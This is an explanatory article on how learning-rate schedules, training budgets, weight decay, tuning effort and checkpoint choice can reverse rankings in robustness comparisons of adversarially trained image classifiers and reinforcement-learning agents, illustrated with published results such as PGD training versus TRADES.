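# How training schedules, curricula and episode counts affect robustness comparisons

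## What a robustness comparison measures and what it means to reproduce one

Robustness is how well a trained model keeps working when its inputs or surroundings differ from those in its training. A robustness comparison tests several models, or several training methods, under the same altered conditions and ranks them by score. The published result is usually a small table, which might show method A at 52% and method B at 50%. Those scores depend on the methods, but also on how long each model trained, how large its learning steps were and which saved copy the researchers tested. The training recipe consists of these settings and everything else about the training run except the method being tested. Other people will rarely use exactly the same recipe, so they need to know whether the ranking depends on it.

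### Small adversarial changes to an image

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Much of the research on attacking classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. An attacker who is allowed to change every pixel slightly can often turn a correctly labelled photograph of a frog into one that still looks like the same frog to a person but that the classifier labels as a truck. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

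A fair test must limit how much the attacker can alter the picture. For CIFAR-10 the limit is usually 8/255. Computers store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately (an ℓ∞ bound), so the attacker can change all 3,072 values in the picture by the full 8 at once.

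Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted alteration. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for such models, explains that computing this share exactly is generally intractable. In practice, researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. Another permitted alteration might still fool the classifier on those images, so the measured share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

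The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ an alteration from the permitted set S, and θ the model's weights. The loss L increases as the model's prediction gets further from the correct label. The inner part searches for the alteration that makes the loss largest, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep that worst-case loss low on average over the data D.

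Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts from a small random alteration. It computes the direction in which each colour value would raise the loss, moves every value a fixed distance that way, and pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. Then it repeats:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(t)},\,y)\Big)$$

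*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses a limit ε of 8/255 and ten steps of size α = 2/255. Eight steps are enough to move a value from one edge of its permitted range to the other, which leaves two for changing direction. This attack is commonly called PGD-10, a label that omits some settings, such as the number of random starts. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) runs it from five random starts when evaluating a model but only one when training it. Training on PGD examples is called PGD adversarial training. TRADES, a well-known variant, balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on attacked ones.

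PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute such failures to its fixed step size and the usual loss function. If a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD no gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing its decisions.

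Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning to the model. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. The attacks run in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Suppose a model labels 840 of 1,000 clean images correctly and the four attacks break 300, 20, 2 and 1 of them. Its robust accuracy is 51.7% and its robust error 48.3%. The first PGD attack alone would have given a robust accuracy of 54%. In a table that mixes the two kinds of score, this 2.3-point difference can exceed the reported gap between methods and put them in the wrong order.

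### Shifted data

Most changes to a model's input are not made by an attacker. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines a distribution shift as any difference between the training and test data distributions. For example, a shift occurs when a tumour detector is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and then used on slides from another.

The best-known artificial example is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog, snow and camera noise, to photographs from the large ImageNet collection, at five severities each. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that networks not be trained on these corruptions. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a 2026 survey, still describes ImageNet-C and its small-image counterpart, CIFAR-10-C,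 as widely used tests. Newer benchmarks apply more realistic changes in graded amounts. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to add snow gradually and records the level at which a classifier first misclassifies the image.

Scores on corrupted images are averages over corruptions and severities, whereas an adversarial score is based on the worst alteration an attack can find for each image. Models can be compared by their average error on corrupted images or by how much that error exceeds their clean error. Suppose model A makes 20% errors on clean images and 50% on corrupted ones, and model B makes 35% and 52%. A makes fewer errors on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate by 30 points, compared with 17 for B. Hendrycks and Dietterich define a measure for each comparison, and the two measures would rank these models in opposite orders.

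### Agents in altered environments

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward, and the environment changes state. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) groups the things that can go wrong in this loop by whether they affect what the agent observes, the action that the environment receives, or the environment itself.

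*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward, by multiplying gravity by factors between 0.6 and 1.4, adding random noise to its sensor readings, or adding a constant 0.05 to every motor command. By default, it makes these changes only after training the agent under normal conditions and freezing it.

An agent is scored by its return, the sum of rewards over one attempt at the task, rather than by the share of labels it gets right. Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Chen and colleagues convert them with 100 × (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min), where R is the agent's mean return and R_min and R_max are fixed reference values for the task. For Hopper, R_min is −20.27 and R_max is 3,234.3, so a mean return of 1,607 becomes a score of 50.

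### Units of training

An update is a single change to the model's weights, usually computed from a small batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128 an epoch takes 391 updates and 200 epochs take 78,200. Doubling the batch size to 256 halves the number of updates for the same number of epochs. Ten-step PGD adds ten gradient computations to every update, so an adversarial epoch takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

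The basic unit of an agent's training is the environment step, in which the agent observes, acts and receives the environment's response. An episode is a run of steps from a start state to an end state. A Hopper episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls, so a million steps could mean 1,000 episodes for an agent that stays upright or 20,000 for one that falls after 50 steps. Two agents trained for the same number of episodes may therefore have trained for very different numbers of steps.

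Episodes are also used to evaluate trained agents. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Chen and colleagues train most methods with five seeds and test each resulting agent for 20 episodes per condition. Each of these methods therefore has 100 test episodes per condition but only five independent training runs. More episodes would measure those five agents' performance more precisely, but would reveal little about how an agent from a sixth run might perform.

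A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Researchers usually test either the last checkpoint or the one that scores best on validation data, which is kept separate from the training and test data. In adversarial training, the two can perform quite differently because of robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training.

### Learning-rate schedules and curricula

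The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In the simplest form of training, where an update subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, a gradient of 0.5 moves a weight by 0.05 when the rate is 0.1 and by 0.005 when it is 0.01. Large steps cover ground quickly and small ones settle into detail, so most recipes lower the rate as training goes on. Here are five schedules for a run of 200 epochs, the last four with settings that Rice and colleagues describe:

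| Schedule | Rule | Epoch 50 | Epoch 90 | Epoch 125 | Epoch 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 throughout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stepwise decay | 0.1, divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Linear decay | 0.1 until epoch 100, straight line to 0.01 at epoch 150, then level | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| Cosine | from 0.1 to 0 along half a cosine wave | 0.085 | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.004 |
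| One-cycle | up from 0 to 0.2 at epoch 80, then down to 0 | 0.125 | 0.183 | 0.125 | 0.042 |

At epoch 125, the one-cycle run's step size is more than twelve times the stepwise run's, even though both runs have used the same data and method for the same number of epochs. Besides the schedule, Pang and colleagues list batch size, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), early stopping and warm-up as training settings, and the adversarial training papers they collected set these in many different combinations.

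A curriculum changes what the model trains on, making the problem easier or harder as training proceeds, whereas a learning-rate schedule changes only the size of the steps towards a solution. In one version that Pang and colleagues test, the perturbation limit rises linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 15 epochs. The attacker may therefore change each colour value by up to about 2.7 out of 255 at epoch 5, and about 5.3 at epoch 10. For an agent, a curriculum might choose the next environment based on the agent's performance so far. Domain randomisation, the usual alternative, draws the environment's parameters at random, regardless of performance.

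### Three senses of reproducing a result

Researchers use reproducibility terms inconsistently, so plain descriptions are safer. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) collects conflicting definitions of repeatability, replicability and reproducibility, and *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) finds eight separate topics under the one word. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) uses "robust" for a finding that survives a new analysis of the same data, not for a model that withstands attacks or conditions such as fog.

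Suppose a paper reports 52.1% robust accuracy for method A and 50.8% for method B. A second team could rerun the paper's code with the same data, settings and seeds. If the team gets the same scores, or very nearly, the published numbers came from that code. The team could also train both methods again with new seeds, keeping the data and settings the same. Scores of 51.6% and 51.0% would suggest that A's lead was partly luck, though A still scores higher.

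Or the team could train both methods under another reasonable recipe, such as one with a different schedule or half as many epochs, and get 54.0 for A and 54.9 for B. Both scores have gone up, but their order has flipped, which is called a ranking reversal. The original paper may contain no mistake, because A was better than B under the recipe it used.

Finding the same order under another training recipe is in one way an easier standard than the other two, since the scores can change. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) similarly calls reproducing an interpretation more general, and often less strict, than reproducing an outcome. But this standard also tests whether the ranking holds when the recipe changes, which reruns and new seeds don't test. It is the standard that matters to anyone who wants to pick a method from a published table and train it their own way.

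A training recipe can be considered "reasonable" if a competent researcher might have chosen it before seeing any results. Some such limit is needed because a learning rate a thousand times too high will ruin any method, and a reversal among ruined models is meaningless. Some recipes will be open to dispute under this test, but every schedule in the table above clearly passes, except perhaps the constant one.

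### How the winner can depend on where training stops

An invented example shows how easily an order can flip. Methods A and B train at a constant learning rate, and someone measures their robust accuracy, in per cent, along the way:

| Epoch | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 40 | 48 | 50 | 49 | 46 | 44 |
| Method B | 30 | 40 | 46 | 49 | 51 | 50 |

Suppose method A learns fast and then declines, while method B learns slowly and ends higher. A researcher who stops both at epoch 50 reports that A is ahead by 8 points. At epoch 100 the two are tied, and at epoch 200 B is ahead by 6.

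All three used a matched budget, meaning equal training for both methods. With native budgets, where each method trains for as long as it did in its original paper, A might get 75 epochs and B 200, and they would tie at 50%. Testing each method's best checkpoint instead of its last reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. B leads by 51% to 50% if training runs to epoch 200, and A leads by 50% to 49% if it ends at epoch 100.

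The constant learning rate keeps this example simple, because a 100-epoch run is the same as the first half of a 200-epoch run. With a cosine schedule, the rate is still 0.05 halfway through a 200-epoch run, but it has fallen to zero by the end of a 100-epoch run, so the two models may score quite differently. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the 200-epoch curves which method would win at 100 epochs. Finding out would require training both methods again on a schedule that ends at epoch 100.

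## Deciding what to hold equal between the models compared

Someone choosing a robust classifier to download can ignore how it was trained. If model A withstands more attacks than model B on the same test images, A is the better choice, even if it trained for four times as long. But someone who plans to train a classifier on their own data needs to know which method works better, and they can't tell from this comparison because A's advantage may come from its extra training.

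Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two examples to distinguish choosing a classifier from choosing a learning algorithm. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells needs the most accurate classifier it can find, because that one classifier goes into the product. A company that sells an email program with a self-updating junk filter has to choose a learning algorithm, because the program will keep building new classifiers from each user's mail. The first company can test its candidates on a large separate set of cells. The second has to train each algorithm several times, because the result also varies with the training data and with random choices such as the initial weights.

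Researchers often test individual trained models and then draw conclusions about the methods that produced them. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared a language-tagging network with itself. For each of seven tasks, they trained 100,000 copies that differed only in seed and split them into two groups, treating each group as a separate method. They repeatedly picked the run with the best development score out of 50 from each group and tested whether the two picks differed significantly on the test data. A sound procedure for comparing methods would find a difference in at most 5% of pairs, but they found one in 9% to 29%, depending on the task. One model in such a pair may well have been better than the other, even though the same method produced both.

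For a claim about released models, then, the tester needs to equalise only the test: the images, the attack and its limit. A claim about methods also requires some control over training. Researchers use five main designs:

| Design | What is equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed recipe | Every training setting outside the method | How well the recipe suits each method |
| Matched budget | The amount of training, in one stated unit | The other settings |
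| Native budget | Each method gets the training its authors gave it | Training length, and usually the rest of the recipe |
| Equal tuning effort | The number of recipes tried for each method | The recipe each method ends up with |
| Each method at its best | The standard of "best score found" | The recipe and the effort spent finding it |

### How far published recipes differ

Pang and colleagues tabulated the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 from their papers and code. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images. The number of updates varied even more, from about 12,000 to 200,000. Most of the recipes cut the learning rate in steps, but at very different points. The first cut came after 60 of 200 epochs in one recipe and after 75 of 76 in another. Nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001.

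Pang and colleagues then changed these settings one at a time. Changing weight decay alone moved robust accuracy by up to about 7 points. On WRN-34-10, a wide 34-layer network common in this literature, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under PGD-10 from 49.45% to 56.60%, and under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy hardly changed (85.87% against 86.07%), so a researcher who chose weight decay by clean accuracy would not have seen the difference in robustness.

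Robust overfitting also began earlier at the smaller values. To test whether this explained the gap, Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting set in, and 0.0005 still gave the more robust model.

The effect of one setting can depend heavily on another. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the same network's accuracy under PGD-10 by 6.4 points. When Pang and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate by four, in proportion to the batch size, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Gradually warming up the learning rate changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than half a point. It is hard to guess in advance which differences between recipes will matter.

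### PGD training against TRADES

Four of the scores that Pang and colleagues report make a neat two-by-two table. All four are AutoAttack accuracies, in per cent, for WRN-34-10 with a limit of 8/255:

| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 | Gain from weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.72 | 52.19 | 3.47 |
| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.89 |
| Gain from TRADES | 2.22 | 1.64 | |

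On average, switching from PGD training to TRADES adds 1.93 points, and switching to the higher weight decay adds 3.18. Weight decay, a setting many readers would skip over, therefore matters more here than the choice of training method.

The effects of method and weight decay don't simply add up. TRADES leads by 2.22 points at the lower weight decay and by 1.64 at the higher one, a difference of −0.58 called the interaction. This difference may be partly due to chance. When Pang and colleagues trained TRADES with five seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 points, or 0.24 in a second set of runs with a slightly different attack limit. If each score in the table varies independently by that much, the interaction has a standard deviation of between 0.20 and 0.48. The average effects of method and weight decay have half that uncertainty and are much larger, so chance is unlikely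 to explain them.

TRADES wins in both columns, but it would have lost if each method had used its customary settings. Rice and colleagues trained their PGD models with a weight decay of 0.0005, which gives 52.19%. The original TRADES code uses 0.0002 and also differs in its batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between a network's layers. While creating attacks, the network can do this with statistics from the current batch (train mode, as in all four cells above) or with stored averages (eval mode, as in the TRADES code). With its own weight decay and eval mode, TRADES scores 51.54%, 0.65 points below PGD training. The lower weight decay lowers the TRADES score by 2.89 points and eval mode raises it by 0.60, which together turn a lead of 1.64 points into a deficit.

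In slides for a 2021 conference talk, Pang and colleagues used weight decay to explain why papers disagreed on whether TRADES or PGD training was better. The TRADES paper compared the two methods at a weight decay of 0.0002 and ranked TRADES higher. In 2020, Rice and colleagues ranked PGD training higher, but they used 0.0005 for PGD training and 0.0002 for TRADES. Gowal and colleagues, also in 2020, used 0.0005 for both and again ranked TRADES higher. According to the slides, none of the three groups was wrong.

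Pang and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for other datasets or other kinds of adversarial training, since all their experiments used CIFAR-10. The size of the effect varies even within CIFAR-10. The same increase in weight decay added only 1.1 points for FastAT and 1.4 for FreeAT, two forms of adversarial training that need less compute.

Earlier work also supports this caution. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied the training attack's limit and the share of attacked images in each batch. They ran each of 50 combinations ten times on handwritten digits and ten times on photographs of house numbers, using a different network for each dataset. The most robust models were in different parts of the grid for the two datasets. In a follow-up search, the best share of attacked images was 86% for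 the digits and 48% for the house numbers.

### One fixed recipe for every method

Each column of the two-by-two table compares two methods under one fixed recipe. The researcher changes only the method, so any gap between the scores comes from the method or from chance. This design also takes the least compute, because it needs no search, and another team can copy it exactly.

Using the same setting for every method can suit one and handicap another. The clearest evidence is from optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven of them for training language models. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, the usual baseline, so any shared value would be a poor setting for at least one of the two.

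Shared training recipes are also often borrowed from earlier work, and may be poorly tuned for the baseline. Several teams had compared new optimisers with AdamW using a recipe borrowed from GPT-3, and reported that the new ones trained up to twice as fast. Wen and colleagues made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast by retuning only AdamW's learning rate in that recipe. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for models of 1.2 billion parameters the speedup was only about 1.1 times. They measured ordinary performance rather than robustness, but a badly chosen weight decay in a robustness baseline would make a new defence look good in the same way.

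A fixed recipe is still a fair choice if the researcher limits the conclusion to that recipe. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for engineers, warns that every setting held constant adds a caveat to the conclusion. For example, a ranking of methods trained with weight decay fixed at 0.0005 may not hold at other values.

### Matched and native budgets

A matched budget suits people with limited computing, who want to know which method gives them the most robust model within that limit. The hard part is choosing the unit. Ten-step adversarial training computes eleven gradients per update and a one-step version computes two, so matching epochs gives the ten-step method five and a half times as much computation. Matching computation instead gives the one-step method 550 epochs for every 100 of the ten-step method, so many that robust overfitting may set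 in unless the researcher allows early stopping. A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning when agents train for unequal numbers of environment steps.

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, went through the candidate units for language models and found fault with each:

- Iterations take longer for some methods than for others.
- Counts of arithmetic operations leave out memory access and how well the work runs in parallel.
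- Clock time varies between machines, and even on one machine with background processes.

One proposal is to time an iteration of each method on the same reference machine and multiply by the number of iterations, even if training runs on other hardware. This gives a budget in hours that other laboratories can reproduce.

Whatever unit the budget is measured in, the learning rate has to finish decaying when the budget runs out. Suppose a baseline and a faster method both train for 100,000 iterations on a cosine schedule, and the faster method takes 10 hours while the baseline takes 15. Comparing them at hour 10 sets a finished model against a baseline that is two thirds of the way through training, with its learning rate still at a quarter of its peak. The baseline might have scored just as well as the faster method if its schedule had ended at hour 10. Kaddour and colleagues found this mistake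 in several of the papers whose methods they tested.

In one comparison, most of the reported gains disappeared when every method had the same number of training hours and a full learning-rate decay. Layer stacking, for example, builds a deep network by copying the layers of a shallower one partway through training. On a test of following instructions, a layer-stacked model scored 38.9 after 6 hours of training, against 34.2 for the baseline. After 12 hours the scores were 39.2 and 38.3, and after 24 hours the baseline led by 39.5 to 38.9. A ranking at one matched budget may therefore not hold at another, so a careful comparison includes at least two budgets. The same applies to tests of whether a model's safeguards survive further training, where the result depends partly on the tester's training budget.

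Training each method at its native budget avoids having to choose a unit. A method's inventors usually know how long it needs to train, and a method designed for slow training may look much worse than it is if someone else shortens its schedule. This comparison also matches what people will do if they run the published code unchanged. But it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of a carefully chosen training recipe, and newer papers can use what the field has learned about recipes since the older ones came out. PGD training beat TRADES only in this kind of comparison.

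### Equal tuning effort

A researcher can give every method the same opportunity for tuning, rather than the same settings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats tuning as part of the method and defines a fair comparison as one where each algorithm gets "a comparable opportunity to perform well". Google's guide gives a procedure for this, in which the researcher lists the settings under study, those to retune separately for each method, and those to fix. The learning rate and its schedule should nearly always be retuned, because their best values tend to shift when anything else changes. Retuning everything would remove the caveats that come with fixing some settings, but the search may then be too sparse to find good values for any method.

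The size of the search can decide the winner. Suppose method A reaches 50% robust accuracy under every recipe, while method B reaches 53% under one recipe in ten and 46% under the rest. After k random trials, A's best score is 50. B's best score is on average

$$53 - 7 \times 0.9^{k}$$

which is 46.7 after one trial, 48.9 after five and 52.1 after twenty. A leads up to eight trials and B leads from nine onwards. Neither ranking is a mistake, since A is the better choice for someone who can afford five trials and B for someone who can afford twenty.

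The ranking of optimisers can depend on how many trials each one gets. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) compares four optimisers over 100 configurations each. DiLoCo had the highest median speed and the fewest failures, but others overtook it as the number of trials grew. AdEMAMix, which had seven settings to tune, needed a much larger search to get near its best. Giving every method the same number of trials can therefore disadvantage those with more settings, because testing every combination of three values per setting takes 27 trials with three settings and 2,187 with seven.

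For agents, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) measures how many tuning trials it takes to rank algorithms, using the ranking after 200 trials per algorithm as the reference. On tasks with discrete actions, agreement with that ranking rose quickly over the first 10 to 25 trials. On continuous control tasks, the best scores levelled off while the ranking was still changing, so a researcher who stops tuning when scores stop improving may stop too early to rank the algorithms. The paper recommends 25 to 50 trials as a compromise. Across the study, settings caused more variation than seeds in 92% of cases.

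The best evidence on robustness itself comes from certified training, which trains a network so that a separate program, called a verifier, can prove for many images that no permitted alteration changes the network's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Papers in this area often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers because retraining and verifying take a lot of computation.

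Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods in one codebase, with one type of schedule, one verifier and a systematic search over settings. On Tiny ImageNet, an older method called CROWN-IBP rose from a published 17.93% to 22.14%, while a newer one, SABR, rose only from 20.46% to 20.96%. This moved CROWN-IBP from 2.5 points behind SABR to 1.2 points ahead. On MNIST digits with a large attack limit, the best newer methods' lead over plain IBP, on which most of the others build, shrank from 0.52 points to 0.15. Mao and colleagues also corrected mistakes in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, so tuning was not the only cause of these changes.

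Tuning for certified accuracy sometimes lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy over its published score but lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy. Whether that is an improvement depends on which accuracy matters more to the user.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned each method for both clean and certified accuracy instead of choosing one. They gave each method 300 trials per benchmark, in three searches of 100, and kept its Pareto front, the models for which no other model from the search was at least as good on both measures and better on one. Most published results fell short of the new fronts, which means that earlier authors had under-tuned even their own methods. At 8/255 the methods performed similarly, but plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were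 best for users who want higher clean accuracy, and SABR and another recent method, MTL-IBP, were best for those who want higher certified accuracy. A table with one score per method would not have shown that the best method depends on which accuracy the user wants.

Even with equal tuning effort, the researcher must decide where to search. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) describes how two reasonable ways of searching can lead to opposite conclusions about which algorithm is better. A range of learning rates that stops just short of method B's best value will hurt B's results however many trials it gets. Google's guide suggests widening the range and searching again if the best trial is near the edge.

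### Each method at its best

A hospital that will spend months tuning whatever method it adopts may want to know how well each method can eventually perform, not which does well after 25 trials. Comparing the best score anyone has achieved with each method comes closest to answering that, and it lets older methods benefit from everything people have learned about them since they were introduced.

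The expected best score rises with the number of trials. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores across training recipes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 10 trials will be about 1.5 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points above. A team that runs 100 trials of its own method and 10 of the baseline can therefore expect to report a one-point lead even though the methods are equally good. If the variation comes from the recipes, the extra point is real, but the baseline could have gained it too with as many trials. The point will disappear when someone retrains the model if the variation comes from random seeds.

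Choosing the best recipe by its score on the test images adds a further bias, because some of its advantage will be a chance fit to those images. The practice is common. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, keeps the checkpoint that scores best on the same images researchers use for their final result.

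Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is customary in their field, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a validation set taken from the training images. Every front got worse. Some of the drop may come from training on a fifth fewer images, but they conclude that earlier papers had substantially overestimated performance. Inflated scores can still rank methods correctly if all the methods gain about equally, but they probably won't gain equally if they had unequal numbers of trials.

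### Factorial designs and cheaper versions

Each design so far gives a ranking under one rule for choosing recipes. A factorial design instead trains every method under every schedule, length or weight decay in the study. The PGD and TRADES table is the smallest possible case. With a factorial design, the researcher can see whether the ranking holds across the whole grid and, if it doesn't, which setting reverses it.

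Each additional setting that is varied multiplies the number of training runs. Three methods, four schedules, three training lengths and two weight decays make 72 combinations, or 360 runs with five seeds each. Few groups have enough compute to do this for adversarial training, so it helps to know what is lost by running fewer combinations.

One option is to start from a default recipe and change one setting at a time. In this example, that takes seven recipes instead of 24, and 105 runs instead of 360. It will detect a ranking reversal caused by a single setting, but will miss one that requires changing two settings together, which can happen with linked settings such as batch size and learning rate.

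Another is to run a balanced part of the grid. With two methods, two schedules and two weight decays, a researcher could train four of the eight combinations:

| Method | Schedule | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stepwise | Low |
| A | Cosine | High |
| B | Stepwise | High |
| B | Cosine | Low |

Each method is trained once with each schedule and once with each weight decay, but the two methods never share a combination. If the cosine schedule works especially well with high weight decay, A's results improve because only A was trained with that pair. The researcher can't tell from the four runs whether A is the better method or had the better combination of settings. This design is only safe when the researcher has good reason to think the settings act independently.

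Drawing recipes at random is often a more efficient way to rank methods. The researcher draws ten of the 24 recipes and trains all three methods under each with five seeds, which takes 150 runs. If A beats B under nine of the ten, that is fair evidence that A wins under most of the 24, though it gives little information about why A lost under the tenth.

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) argues generally for exploring a whole space of settings instead of a few hand-picked points. In one of its examples, changing the learning rate changes whether Adam or stochastic gradient descent with momentum looks like the better optimiser. The researcher still chooses the space, but publishing the settings and ranges lets critics identify missing ones and run them.

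Earlier tuning runs can help in deciding which settings to include. Kaulen and colleagues used their trials to estimate how much of the variation in score each setting accounted for. For plain IBP, the weights that balance clean loss against certified loss during training were highly important on every benchmark. They were also important for CROWN-IBP, although later work had dropped them as unnecessary. Even a setting that matters a great deal won't change the order of the methods if it helps them all equally, so the settings most worth crossing with the methods are those whose best value differs between methods.

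## Training length and the choice of checkpoint

Training an ordinary image classifier for longer seldom makes it worse on test images, so researchers tend to train for as long as they can and test the last checkpoint. In adversarial training, this habit can lower robust accuracy by several points, because robust accuracy usually peaks partway through the run and then declines. If researchers test one method near its peak and another long after its own, the measured gap can be larger than any real difference between the two.

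### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training for 200 epochs, using a stepwise learning rate schedule. Training looked normal for the first 100 epochs. The learning rate then dropped, and robust test error fell sharply, soon reaching 43.2%. After that, robust training error kept falling while robust test error rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs.

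Robust overfitting shows up only on attacked images that the network has not trained on. Clean test error fell from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so anyone who watched only clean accuracy would have thought the network was still improving. The network also kept improving on attacked training images.

Rice and colleagues found it on four datasets, both under the usual ℓ∞ limit and under an ℓ2 limit, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. These are their robust test errors, in per cent:

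| Dataset | Attack limit | Best checkpoint | End of training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
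| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows are the least certain. Rice and colleagues produced them by continuing to train models that another group had released, and the results varied widely between epochs. Under the ℓ∞ limit, robust error had a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. Clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the network was getting worse at the task in general.

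No single stopping epoch would suit all these cases. The decline began after the first cut in the learning rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but before any cut on SVHN, and after only nine epochs under the ℓ2 limit. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 runs at attack limits from 2/255 to 8/255 and finds that robust overfitting is more severe at the larger limits. A poorly chosen checkpoint will therefore usually distort a comparison more at 8/255 than at 2/255.

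Rice and colleagues found that widening the network improved its best checkpoint, but a large gap remained between the best and final checkpoints at every width they tested.

### PGD training and TRADES at the same stage

The TRADES paper reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, using an early checkpoint. The released code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. Many researchers took the result as a substantial advance on PGD training, which reaches 51.4% after 200 epochs. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES on the 200-epoch schedule, its robust error rose to 50.6%, reducing its lead over PGD training from 8 points to 0.8.

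Testing both methods at the same stage gives a very different picture:

| Robust test error (%) | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES | 45.0 | 50.6 |

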